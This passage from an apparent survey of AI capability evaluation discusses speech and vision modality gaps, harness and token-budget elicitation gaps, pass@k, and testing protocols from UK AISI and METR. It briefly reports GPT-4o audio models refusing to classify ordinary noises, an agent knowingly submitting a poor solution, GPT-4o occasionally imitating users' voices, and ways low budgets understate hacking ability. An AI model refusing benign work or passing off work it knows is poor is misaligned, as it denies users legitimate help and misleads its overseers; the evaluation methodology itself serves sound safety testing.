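Models trained with full fine-tuning and with LoRA score about the same on speech. But full fine-tuning lowered text scores by 14.1 points and left a modality gap of 11.0, while LoRA lowered them by 3.4 points and left a gap of 21.9. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the decline comes mainly from the modality gap. That is true of the overall average and of the LoRA models, but text regression accounts for more than half of the loss with full fine-tuning. A tester who compared only the gaps would rank full fine-tuning well ahead, although its gap is smaller only because its text scores are worse.

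In an extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B's score on following exact instructions fell from 71.1 to 17.9 in writing after full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned version scored 13.9 in speech, a modality gap of just four points. The LoRA version scored 59.2 in writing and 21.1 in speech. The training data may explain the drop, since chatty single replies give a model little practice in following precise instructions about format.

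Including the refusal test makes the losses look smaller, because most of the models refused nearly everything they should have in both forms. Refusing is also a tendency rather than a capability. Without the refusal test, the three averages are 62.1, 51.2 and 31.5, a total loss of about 31 points.

The gap also changes during training. For the LoRA version of Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 40.9 points after 2,000 steps to 19.0 after 10,000, when training stopped.

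### A cascade supplies the missing earlier score

A text-only model cannot take in a recording, so testers cannot directly measure how well it handled speech before the upgrade. They can instead use a cascade, in which one model transcribes the recording and the text model answers the transcript.

Systems that transcribe speech and pass the text to a language model can perform much better than the speech models meant to replace them. Xiang and colleagues cite VoiceBench results in which Whisper combined with Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.06, while LLaMA-Omni, a speech model built on the same kind of Llama backbone, scored 37.51. Adding a transcriber to the text model therefore already gave better answers to spoken questions than LLaMA-Omni did. LLaMA-Omni's score alone could suggest that training had given Llama a new but poor ability to answer them.

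A cascade also scored higher on another spoken-dialogue benchmark, where Whisper with Qwen2-7B scored 78.13 and Freeze-Omni, which uses the same language model, scored 48.28. Freeze-Omni's developers kept the language model's weights frozen, so a loss of text ability can't explain the difference. However, the benchmark may favour cascades because it scores a transcript of the spoken reply.

In a safety evaluation, adding a speech transcriber counts as part of elicitation, because transcribers are cheap, widely available, and usable without access to the model's weights. Evaluators of a text-only model should therefore assume that users can also talk to it.

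The starting scores of 69.3 in the Xiang experiment also seem to be cascade scores. The paper describes them as the base models' results on text, but the loss of 8.79 points matches exactly when it is calculated from the score of Whisper plus the unmodified backbone. If they are cascade scores, the original models would probably have scored higher on the correct text than on Whisper's transcripts, and the adapted models lost more text ability than the paper reports.

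When a cascade transcribes speech and passes the text to a language model, the drop in score depends on the model. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, compared correct text with Whisper transcripts on the two multiple-choice parts of VoiceBench. Transcription lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B from 73.3 to 65.7 and that of Microsoft's Phi-4-7B from 79.4 to 73.4, but that of Qwen2.5-7B only from 77.7 to 75.6. All three used the same transcriber, and its mistakes seem to affect some models more than others, so a cascade score is a poor substitute for a text score even when the transcriber is good.

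### Voice assistants on hard problems

Most people who talk to a model expect it to answer aloud and immediately, which none of the tests above required. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 voice systems under these conditions. Their benchmark, VERA, has 2,931 items from five existing text benchmarks that cover competition mathematics, web search, graduate-level science, tracking details in long documents, and factual recall.

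OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime solved 6.1% of the mathematics problems, and the company's text model GPT-5 solved 74.8%. Averaged over the five subjects, the best voice model scored 11.3% and the best text model 54.0%. (The two GPT-5 figures come from different settings. The 74.8% is at low reasoning effort, and the 54.0% is at high effort, where the mathematics score was 63.5%.)

GPT-5 and GPT-realtime are different models, so these numbers do not strictly measure a modality gap. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of the channel. They chose not to give the voice models written questions, reasoning that a model built for quick replies stays that way whatever the input. That choice is reasonable for measuring what a customer loses by talking instead of typing, but it does not show how much of the loss comes from speech.

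Much of the 43-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-realtime may not come from the switch to speech. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, averaged 16.5% when it worked in text (10.4% in mathematics), only about five points above GPT-realtime's average. If GPT-realtime is closer to GPT-4o than to GPT-5 in underlying ability, most of the difference comes from comparing a stronger model with a weaker one. The text models could also search the web, while GPT-realtime is listed without that tool.

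Lin and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the channel by building a cascade that transcribed the question, passed it to GPT-5, and used a Llama model to turn GPT-5's reasoning into a short spoken answer. The cascade solved 59.1% of the mathematics problems, 15.7 points below GPT-5 in text. On long documents it scored 0.2%, compared with 80.8% for GPT-5 in text, because those answers have to match a passage word for word and the Llama model rephrased them. Excluding long documents, the cascade averaged 33.7% and GPT-5 44.4%. Much of the remaining loss therefore arose in producing the spoken answer, after GPT-5 had finished reasoning.

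The cascade took 10.5 seconds on average to start speaking, and no system that started within 1.5 seconds scored above 11%. Lin and colleagues suspect that talking conflicts with reasoning, because a text model can revise its work before it answers, while a voice model can't take back what it has already said. They tested this by switching on a "thinking" mode in Audio Flamingo 3, an open model from NVIDIA. The delay rose from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, while the average score went from 1.7% to 1.5%. The test was weak because Audio Flamingo 3 solved none of the mathematics problems in either mode, so the result doesn't show whether extra time would help a better model.

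### How the gap varies with the task

In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the same questions as text and as speech. The questions came from SpeechMMLU, which covers knowledge of many subjects, and from a set of reasoning puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). All four models did worse with speech on both tests, but the size of the drop varied widely.

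| Points lost when the questions are spoken | SpeechMMLU | BBH puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.3 | 12.8 |
| MiniCPM-o | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA-Omni | about 59 | about 12 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.1 | 2.2 |

Qwen2-Audio's small drop in score on the puzzles doesn't show that it understands speech well, because the model was guessing in both forms and its score had little room to fall. The puzzles have two possible answers, and Hsu and colleagues found that the model gave the correct one a probability close to 50% in each form.

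Most of Qwen2.5-Omni's loss on BBH came from one type of puzzle, which describes a chain of people who each claim that the previous one lies or tells the truth, and asks whether the last person is truthful. The model solved 89.6% of these puzzles as text but only 52.0% as speech, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On navigation puzzles, it scored 58.0% in both forms. The names in the truth-telling puzzles may be part of the cause, because a model that loses track of one person can't follow the rest of the chain. Whisper's word error rate on these puzzles was 9.7%, about three times as high as on the other types.

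A gap in scores is also a net figure. In one run of 1,000 BBH puzzles, Qwen2.5-Omni got 233 right only in writing and 107 right only in speech, a gap of 12.6 points. Some of these 340 disagreements must be luck, since the puzzles offer only two choices. Still, a model can change its answer on about a third of the questions while its score falls by about a sixth, here from 74.1% to 61.5%.

The best way to feed speech to this model also depends on the test. Transcribing the speech first raised its score on BBH from 59.9% to 67.4% but lowered its score on SpeechMMLU from 70.2% to 59.2%. Hsu and colleagues point out that transcribing first changes the layout of the question as well as the words, so transcription errors may not explain the drop. A tester who wants the best possible score has to try both methods.

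Some newer commercial models score almost the same from speech as from text on easier tasks. In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)*, Allauzen, Bagby and colleagues (2026) asked models spoken questions in many languages about a written passage. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.588 from the recordings and 0.589 from correct transcripts. The team works at Google, which makes Gemini, but the audio version of OpenAI's GPT-4o also came fairly close, scoring 0.555 from recordings and 0.589 from transcripts.

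Near-parity here is compatible with the VERA results, because only a brief question was spoken and the passage containing the answer was always in writing. VERA's mathematics problems took 44 seconds to read out on average, and each needed a long argument. The test may also be too insensitive to reveal a gap. Four quite different models scored between 0.581 and 0.589 on correct text, so something other than the model's ability may be limiting the scores. Allauzen and colleagues warn that a narrow gap can mean a model does badly in both forms, and they found clear gaps on most of their other tasks. For example, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.801 from audio and 0.836 from text when sorting spoken requests by what the user wanted.

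Training can narrow the gap too. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a speech model, built on Phi-4-7B, with about 10,000 multiple-choice questions, each in written and spoken form. They rewarded correct answers and also rewarded the model for processing a spoken question similarly to its written version. Its score on speech rose from 63.2 to 79.8, slightly above the original text model's 79.4 on written questions.

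On that comparison, the gap has closed. But the training also raised the model's text score, from 78.4 to 83.8, so the same checkpoint is still 4.0 points worse on speech than on text, down from 15.2 before training. A developer deciding whether to replace a text model with this one should use the comparison with the original. The comparison within the new model shows whether the input channel still matters. The tests were multiple-choice, like the training questions, so neither figure measures performance on long open-ended problems.

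### Why the same words can lead to different answers

Mishearing explains some of the errors. One of the models that Xiang and colleagues trained answered "Breton" when asked in writing what people speak in Brittany, but when asked aloud, it replied that the main language of Britain is English. Other errors occur even when the model interprets the question correctly. A model named the Asian giant hornet when asked in writing for the biggest wasp. When the question was spoken, its answer was about wasps but named the tarantula hawk.

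Xiang and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in the vectors that a model produces for speech and for text at each layer. In the LoRA models, the gap was smaller when the speech and text vectors pointed in more similar directions. This similarity accounted for about 75% of the variation in gap size between checkpoints, but only 39% with full fine-tuning. They then took the three pieces of speech in each question that matched the text worst and rotated their vectors to point in the same direction as the text vectors. Accuracy on factual questions rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points in three of the four models they tried and fell by 3.6 points in the other.

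A model can represent speech and text similarly and still do worse on spoken questions. Hsu and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the representations of speech and text are similar in the middle layers but diverge later. Over the last six of Qwen2.5-Omni's 28 layers, the model comes to clearly favour one answer when the question is written. On questions it gets right only in writing, it favours the correct answer less when the question is spoken. It appears to process the spoken question but fail to select the answer. In Qwen2-Audio, the representations differ even in the middle layers. Developers would probably need different remedies for these models, even where the gap between written and spoken scores is the same size.

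### Turning written tests into speech

Few benchmarks were originally recorded as audio, so testers usually convert written ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how the company had a speech synthesiser read existing questions aloud, played the audio to GPT-4o, and in most cases marked only the words of the reply. This let OpenAI reuse many existing tests and the tools for marking them.

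OpenAI acknowledges several limits to testing a model with synthesised speech. Equations, program code and text whose meaning depends on spacing or symbols are awkward to read aloud, so the company left out or rewrote questions containing them. If the synthesiser misreads a question, the tester may blame the model for the mistake. Synthetic speech also lacks the background noise, interruptions and varied intonation of real conversations. A transcript of the model's reply does not record strange sounds or the use of the wrong voice.

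Leaving out questions that are awkward to convert to speech matters most when testing capability. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's spoken performance on trivia, common sense, passage completion, and a selection of school and college subjects that excluded those heavy in mathematical or scientific notation. Qwen3-Omni's text ability fell most in mathematics when it gained new input types, and VERA found some of the largest differences between voice and text there too. Removing such questions can therefore make a speech model look closer to its text counterpart than it is.

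OpenAI used these tests to compare 27 human voices from many countries with three standard synthetic ones. The model did slightly worse with the human voices, but the difference was not significant. This is useful evidence about accents. However, OpenAI did not use the tests to compare speech with text, so we don't know how much scores differ between the two.

OpenAI compared GPT-4o's safety in text and audio. The model avoided unsafe replies 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio, and avoided needless refusals 81% of the time in text and 82% in audio. These tendencies carried over well, but we can't infer from them whether reasoning does too, because reasoning depends on the model keeping track of many steps.

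VERA screened about 22,000 items, dropped those that needed a diagram or required the listener to remember too much, and used a language model to rewrite the rest for speech, changing "≥" to "greater than or equal to", for example. This kept competition mathematics in the test, but the spoken questions differ from the originals, so a fair comparison needs the text model to answer the rewritten versions too. A manual check of 200 items found that the rewriting preserved their meaning.

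### Tasks that text cannot carry

When the answer depends on how something sounds, models instead score higher with audio than with text. Hsu and colleagues also used MMSU, a test of spoken-language understanding in which stress, pauses, emotion or background sound can matter. (VoiceBench includes a different test with the same name.) On its 2,420 reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with audio than with text alone, and MiniCPM-o scored 26.9 points higher.

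Part of Qwen2.5-Omni's advantage on audio over text comes from how its answers were graded. The grading program could not parse 257 of the model's text replies and one of its audio replies, so it marked them wrong. Even if all 257 text replies had been correct, the text score would have risen by only 10.6 points, and audio would still lead by more than 23 points.

The 34-point difference measures how much of the test cannot be conveyed in text, so it would be a mistake to call it a negative modality gap. On questions about how a recording continues, both models scored 99% or more from audio but 22.7% from text, roughly what guessing would give with four options. The written prompt evidently lacked the information they needed. A text-only evaluation would have missed the whole difference.

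Sounds other than speech have no written version, so the useful comparison is with older, specialised software, which may already do what is new for a language model. Allauzen and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash ranked the right labels for a set of everyday noises much less precisely than LAION CLAP, a far smaller model made for matching sounds with text (0.218 against 0.432). Gemini did better on another measure, which gives credit for finding more of the correct labels.

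Refusals complicate these tests. GPT-4o's audio models declined to classify noises or guess a speaker's gender, saying they were unable to. Allauzen and colleagues counted these refusals as failures, which accurately reflects what a user gets by asking in the ordinary way, but it is unknown whether the models' weights contain the ability.

The same problem arises with recognising people by their voices, which can be used for surveillance. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to do this, and the share it refused rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. These figures measure how reliably the model refuses. A tester would need a version without the refusal training to learn how well the model could identify people if someone removed that training.

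Some behaviors appear only when people use the new channel, so text tests can't reveal them. While testing GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed that on rare occasions the model replied in an imitation of the user's voice. The company added a program that cuts off the audio when the voice changes.

### GPT-4's exams with and without pictures

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an early comparison of exam results for GPT-4 with and without vision. The model is long out of date, but its mixed results are still instructive. On the quantitative part of the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, GPT-4 scored 157 without vision and 163 with it, a rise from about the 62nd percentile of test-takers to the 80th. With vision, its score also rose from 48 to 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, a school mathematics competition, but fell from 36 to 30 on the AMC 10, which is for younger students.

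The changes in AMC scores are too small to support the conclusion that pictures help with harder mathematics and hurt with easier mathematics. An AMC paper has 25 questions worth six points each, so the rise equals two questions and the fall equals one. For a model that gets ten of 25 right, chance alone typically moves the result by √(25 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 2.4 questions, which is about 15 points and larger than either change. The score on the verbal part of the GRE also rose by four points with vision, although pictures play little part in that test.

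Of the 34 exam results that OpenAI lists, 25 were the same with and without vision, seven were higher with vision and two were lower. Vision evidently made no large difference to exam performance overall.

The totals can't show how well GPT-4 read pictures, because they mix questions that have a figure with questions that don't. Suppose a fifth of the questions on an exam depend on a diagram, and seeing it raises the model's accuracy on those from 30% to 60%. The total then rises by only six percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for random variation. Scoring the questions with figures separately would show the full 30-point gain.

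### What a written laboratory test can miss

Similar dilution could hide a change that matters for safety. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can help a novice whose biology experiment has failed. In practice, the novice may have a photograph of a culture dish or a stained gel and not know which detail matters. A written test question has to describe the photograph, so its writer has already decided which details are worth mentioning, which is often the hardest part of the diagnosis.

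A text-only evaluation could therefore overstate how much the model helps a novice, if the model reasons well from an expert's description but misses the same signs in the photograph, or understate it, if the model can spot a problem the novice couldn't have described. The error could affect even a model that takes no images, because the novice can have a different model describe the photograph first. Using two models this way is the image version of a cascade, and it provides the same kind of earlier score.

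The GPT-4o system card gives only general information about how input type affects scores. OpenAI ran most of its tests for severe risks on the model's text and vision abilities, not its voice, and reported that these abilities brought no new risks beyond those it had described for GPT-4 and GPT-4 with vision. Because GPT-4 with vision could already read images, this comparison does not show what images add. To measure that, an evaluator would give one model the same failed experiments three times: as photographs, as descriptions by an expert, and as descriptions by a novice or a separate image model.

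## How prompts, tools and computing time change scores without retraining

A model with the same weights and input type can score much higher on the same questions if the tester puts more effort into elicitation. The size of the elicitation gap depends on how much further effort the tester counts.

### Why the gap has no value without a budget

Keep the weights w, the input channel c and the test t fixed. Let e₀ be the set-up that produced the first score, and let F be the further effort allowed, in dollars, tokens or hours of work. Then

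```
gap(F) = max S(w, c, e, t) − S(w, c, e₀, t)
```

where the maximum covers e₀ and every other set-up that a tester could reach with effort F. The gap can only grow as F grows, and nothing in the definition fixes where it stops.

*More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates models' time horizons on hacking tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 2-hour figure is therefore accurate for the smaller budget but about 12 hours too low for the larger one. Nobody has measured the difference at a billion tokens. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic work on AI capabilities, concludes more generally that a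 capability claim applies only to the configuration tested if it leaves out the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing time used.

A test of how much prompts, tools or computing time change a model's score should keep the model's weights fixed. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, did this in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). To measure how much OpenAI's Codex harness helps a model, METR ran GPT-5 in it and left out GPT-5-Codex, a related model that OpenAI had trained for such work. GPT-5-Codex might have scored higher, but METR could not then have separated the effect of the harness from the effect of the training.

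### Telling a gap from luck

Small tests can produce an apparent elicitation gap by chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of three models in four harnesses, with one run of each combination on the same 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's success rate was 0.667 in its best harness and 0.400 in its worst, a difference of four tasks. But the noise in a single run was about 0.133, or two tasks.

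If four equally good harnesses each had an independent error of that size, the best and worst would differ by about 0.27 on average (2.06 × 0.133). The real errors are probably not independent, because all four harnesses ran on the same tasks, so chance alone would usually produce a smaller spread. Still, a spread of 0.267 is weak evidence of a real difference. Better evidence is that the ReAct harness did worst with all three models. If the harnesses were equally good, the same one would come last all three times only about one time in 16.

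When a tester tries many set-ups and reports the highest score, that score is partly due to luck. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) therefore recommends improving the set-up on a development set and then running it on separate test tasks, where the earlier luck does not carry over.

### What prompts and tools add

A prompt with a few solved examples shows the model what kind of answer the tester wants. Asking the model to work step by step lets it do more calculation, because it does a roughly fixed amount for each token it writes, and it can refer back to earlier steps. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed early examples of such results. Prompting Google's 62-billion-weight PaLM to reason in steps improved its school mathematics more than growing it to 540 billion weights would have.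 Developers have since trained models to reason before answering without being asked, so the same prompt probably adds less today.

Tools can do work that a model does badly. A calculator multiplies long numbers accurately, and a search engine finds facts that the model never learned. But access to a tool does not guarantee a better score. Davidson and colleagues describe Toolformer, a model of under 7 billion weights that its developers had fine-tuned to use several tools. It beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, but access to a translation system did not significantly improve its translations.

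Current models can also build tools for themselves. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for guards on patrol. Another program checked its predictions against what happened in the game. The model no longer had to track every guard in its own reasoning, where one mistake could ruin a plan.

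### One model with two harness scores

*MedicalHarness* (2026) distinguishes three jobs of a harness: choosing what the model sees, carrying out its actions and ending the run. Each can lower a model's score. The model may lose its earlier notes, a correct action may fail because of its format, or the run may stop just before the model reaches a solution.

On the same day in September 2026, ARC Prize published two top scores for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which lets it remember more of its earlier work.

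These best scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, maximum for the first and high for the second. With high effort in both harnesses, the score rose 45.1 points, from 54.8% to 99.9%.

Memory matters so much here partly because ARC-AGI-3 scores a model by comparing the number of moves it makes with the number people needed. A model that forgets a rule and has to rediscover it loses points even if it eventually wins. Better memory also reduced the computing needed. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

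Press reports compared Astra's score of 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) notes that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is 54.9 points above Sol. The remaining 37.2 points came from changes in how ARC Prize ran Astra.

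### When a specialised harness adds nothing measurable

METR's comparison had a very different result. Critics had suspected that its general-purpose harnesses understated models' software engineering ability, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into their own products, Claude Code and Codex. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It had measured GPT-5 in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and has copies of the model rate them. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the same tasks.

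METR found no significant difference between harnesses in either model's time horizon, which in its work usually means the length of task a model completes half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR also worried that Claude Code might need more tokens, so it raised the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million, but the preliminary horizon barely changed.

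The transcripts suggest why products built for programmers did no better. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. A programmer using either product would have answered the offer or asked for another try. METR's versions of both harnesses were also rough, and METR thinks better prompts could have helped moderately. The result is good evidence against a large hidden gap for these two models, but it does not show that the harnesses are equal.

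Other comparisons are just as mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two scores for Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software: 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of at most 8 points between harnesses for the same model, and only the largest was statistically clear, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. On investment-banking tasks, *BankerToolBench* (2026) likewise reports that the harness had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time. If a safety test sets a tight token limit, a harness that uses more tokens could lower a model's score.

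These results suggest that fixing a serious defect in a harness, such as lost memory, can add tens of points, while replacing one adequate harness with another often adds only a few. But it is hard to know in advance whether a harness is adequate for a given model. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three common designs on questions that require an assistant to look things up and reason over several steps. The choice of design changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by as much as 28 points on the harder questions. Starace had predicted before running the tests that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but Opus, the strongest Anthropic model in the comparison, gained the most from structured designs on those harder questions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harnesses, finds that a harness's complexity does not predict its effectiveness.

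### Many attempts at the same task

A tester can also run a model several times and keep the best answer. If the model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

p = 0.02, k = 256:   1 − 0.98^256 = 0.994
```

A model that solves a task 2% of the time would look incapable in most single runs, but has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A 2% success rate is therefore high for an attacker who can try repeatedly and knows when an attempt has worked.

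The formula applies to a single task and can be badly wrong if p is an average over many tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 4% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its average is 2%, but 256 attempts at each task will solve only about half of them. Repeated failures on a task then share a cause, such as a missing fact or a misreading that the model repeats every time, so they are not independent.

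*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by UK AISI researchers, shows how far real results can fall below the formula's prediction. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, models averaged 41.7% when they spent a whole token budget on one attempt. Splitting the same budget among ten attempts, and counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the average to 60.6%. With p = 0.417 and k = 10, the formula predicts 99.5%. Part of the gap may come from the smaller budget per attempt, but the formula also doesn't account for differences between questions and between models.

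Splitting a computing budget across several attempts can lower scores. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, presumably because some problems need sustained work.

The formula also assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer. Thorough tests can check a program, and logging in can check a password, but advice on a failed experiment has no such ready check. Suppose the model is right 2% of the time and a checker passes every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Then only 29% of the answers that pass are correct (0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05)). Taking the most common answer needs no checker, but it works only if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one.

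Repeated attempts also help only if a failure doesn't prevent the next try. For example, an intruder whose first mistake sets off an alarm may not get another 255 tries, so a pass@256 score would overstate the risk.

### How much a larger token budget adds

McFadyen and colleagues measured how scores change as models get more computing time. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. All five used the same simple ReAct-style harness. They also added earlier UK AISI data on two sets of hacking tasks, which brought the total to 12 models.

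The models received large token budgets and could submit up to 999 answers per run. The harness summarised old messages when a conversation grew long. In half the runs, it reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. The table gives average gains over both kinds of run.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
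|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software engineering are small mainly because the starting budget was already high. UK AISI's summary of the research reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. This is consistent with the small gains, because most of the improvement comes at budgets below those that published tests already use. HealthBench scores, by contrast, levelled off within 16,000 tokens, perhaps because the questions depend on knowledge that longer thinking cannot supply. McFadyen and colleagues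 say the harness or the marking could also be responsible.

The gain on HLE was 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right, feedback that a real user might not have, and 8.3 points when they were not. Even the lower figure is generous, because the team credited a run if any of its answers was correct, even if the model could not have identified which one. When the team counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The FrontierMath average is also uncertain, because it comes from 12 problems and results varied widely between models.

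The clearest evidence that ordinary token budgets hide dangerous abilities comes from hacking tasks. UK AISI had found earlier in 2026 that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of its shorter tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve. In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished until it had at least 30 million tokens. UK AISI cautions that its samples are too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

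A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. UK AISI estimates that a model uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, and millions on work that takes an hour. Newer models have the most to gain on long tasks, so the limit also changes the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend in hacking time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

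### Converting a gain into training compute

A seven-point gain on a mathematics test may represent a very different improvement from a seven-point gain on a test of factual recall. To compare such gains, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit in 2023, the compute-equivalent gain. They start with a model trained using compute C and measure its score with and without an enhancement, such as a tool or prompting method. They then estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

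The estimate of C′ comes from a scaling curve, which plots scores against training compute for models of the same family. If every tenfold increase in compute adds a points, an enhancement that adds g points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(g/a):

```
a = 10 points, g = 7 points:   10^(7/10) ≈ 5
a = 5 points,  g = 7 points:   10^(7/5)  ≈ 25
```

A large value can mislead. In the second line, the enhancement adds the same seven points but appears five times as valuable, because extra training compute helps less on that test. The value becomes enormous when extra compute hardly helps. Davidson and colleagues calculated a 1.2-million-fold gain from combining fine-tuning with majority voting on competition mathematics, and called some of their estimates from this formula implausibly high.

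Where they had no curve, they compared pairs of models. In one case, a 6-billion-weight GPT-3 model generated 100 answers to each problem, and a fine-tuned checker chose among them. This beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-weight model trained with about 26 times as much compute, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26 times.

Most of the surveyed enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning, where needed, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

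Davidson and colleagues took their scores from the papers that introduced each technique rather than running their own experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers may have chosen benchmarks on which their technique did well. Many of the curves were based on very few models, and one estimate of about 400 times came from only two data points. The method also cannot measure gains on tasks that a bare model cannot attempt, because there is no starting score. The team had little confidence in individual figures but thought that together they showed the typical size of the benefit. That conclusion applies to the models of 2023. Developers have since built several of these techniques into their products, so adding them again would probably gain less.

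### UK AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

Testers can spend months improving a harness without knowing which changes helped. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) describes a checklist meant to make this work more systematic. Its main elements are listed below in the order a tester would need them.

1. Choose a suitable baseline and a specific type of analysis. Without a baseline score, there is nothing to measure a gain against.
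2. Run a pilot study, which can expose a broken tool or an unclear task before the expensive runs begin.
3. Keep development data out of the final test and allow for differences between the two. Otherwise a prompt may succeed because its writer had seen the questions.
4. Find and fix egregious failures, and make sure the model uses its external tools properly.
5. Exhaust the prompting techniques that could help, including step-by-step reasoning, and build a harness suited to the task.
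6. Report the results in a consistent format, including negative ones, so that colleagues do not repeat a failed experiment.

UK AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as norms that will change with experience. The international evaluation network NAAIMES (2026) has since included elicitation experiments in its guidance for outside testers.

Fixing failures requires judgement, because the test causes some and the model causes others. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, testers may correct failures caused by the test, which METR calls spurious, even in the final run. In METR's harness comparison, for example, the marking program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR marked those runs again. If the model chose a bad plan, testers may try to improve its planning on the development tasks, but bad plans in the final test count as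 failures.

The protocol also has evaluators specify whom the experiment is meant to represent. People who might misuse a model differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing they can afford, so each has a different F in the definition of the gap. A result from 50 million tokens and a carefully built harness shows what a capable group with money could do, and it may be a poor guide to what a novice with a free account could do.

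### Does heavy elicitation measure the harness instead of the model?

Critics of heavy elicitation argue that, with enough engineering, a score reflects the engineers' work rather than the model's ability. They are sometimes right. With a hand-made harness for ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% in an environment the harness builders had not prepared for. Testing on tasks the builders have never seen exposes this problem.

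Another check is to test different models in the same harness. *MedicalHarness* separates the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, the interaction between them and differences between repeated runs. Results from ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the harness alone does not determine the score. With retained reasoning and condensed conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games with the same two kinds of feature. The public games had been easier for Sol in the official harness, so the difference in games probably does not explain Astra's lead. These features store and summarise what the model has already worked out and do not supply solutions.

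Even with a minimal harness, a model's score depends partly on the harness, which determines what the model can see and when it must stop. The harness may also suit one developer's models better than another's. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so using either harness for both models would put one of them at a disadvantage.

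The objection matters less for a safety decision than for a ranking, because criminals can use harnesses too. The evaluator still needs to know how hard the harness would be to build or obtain. If a specialist team took six months to build it, the result shows what a similar team could do.

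## How far further training moves a score

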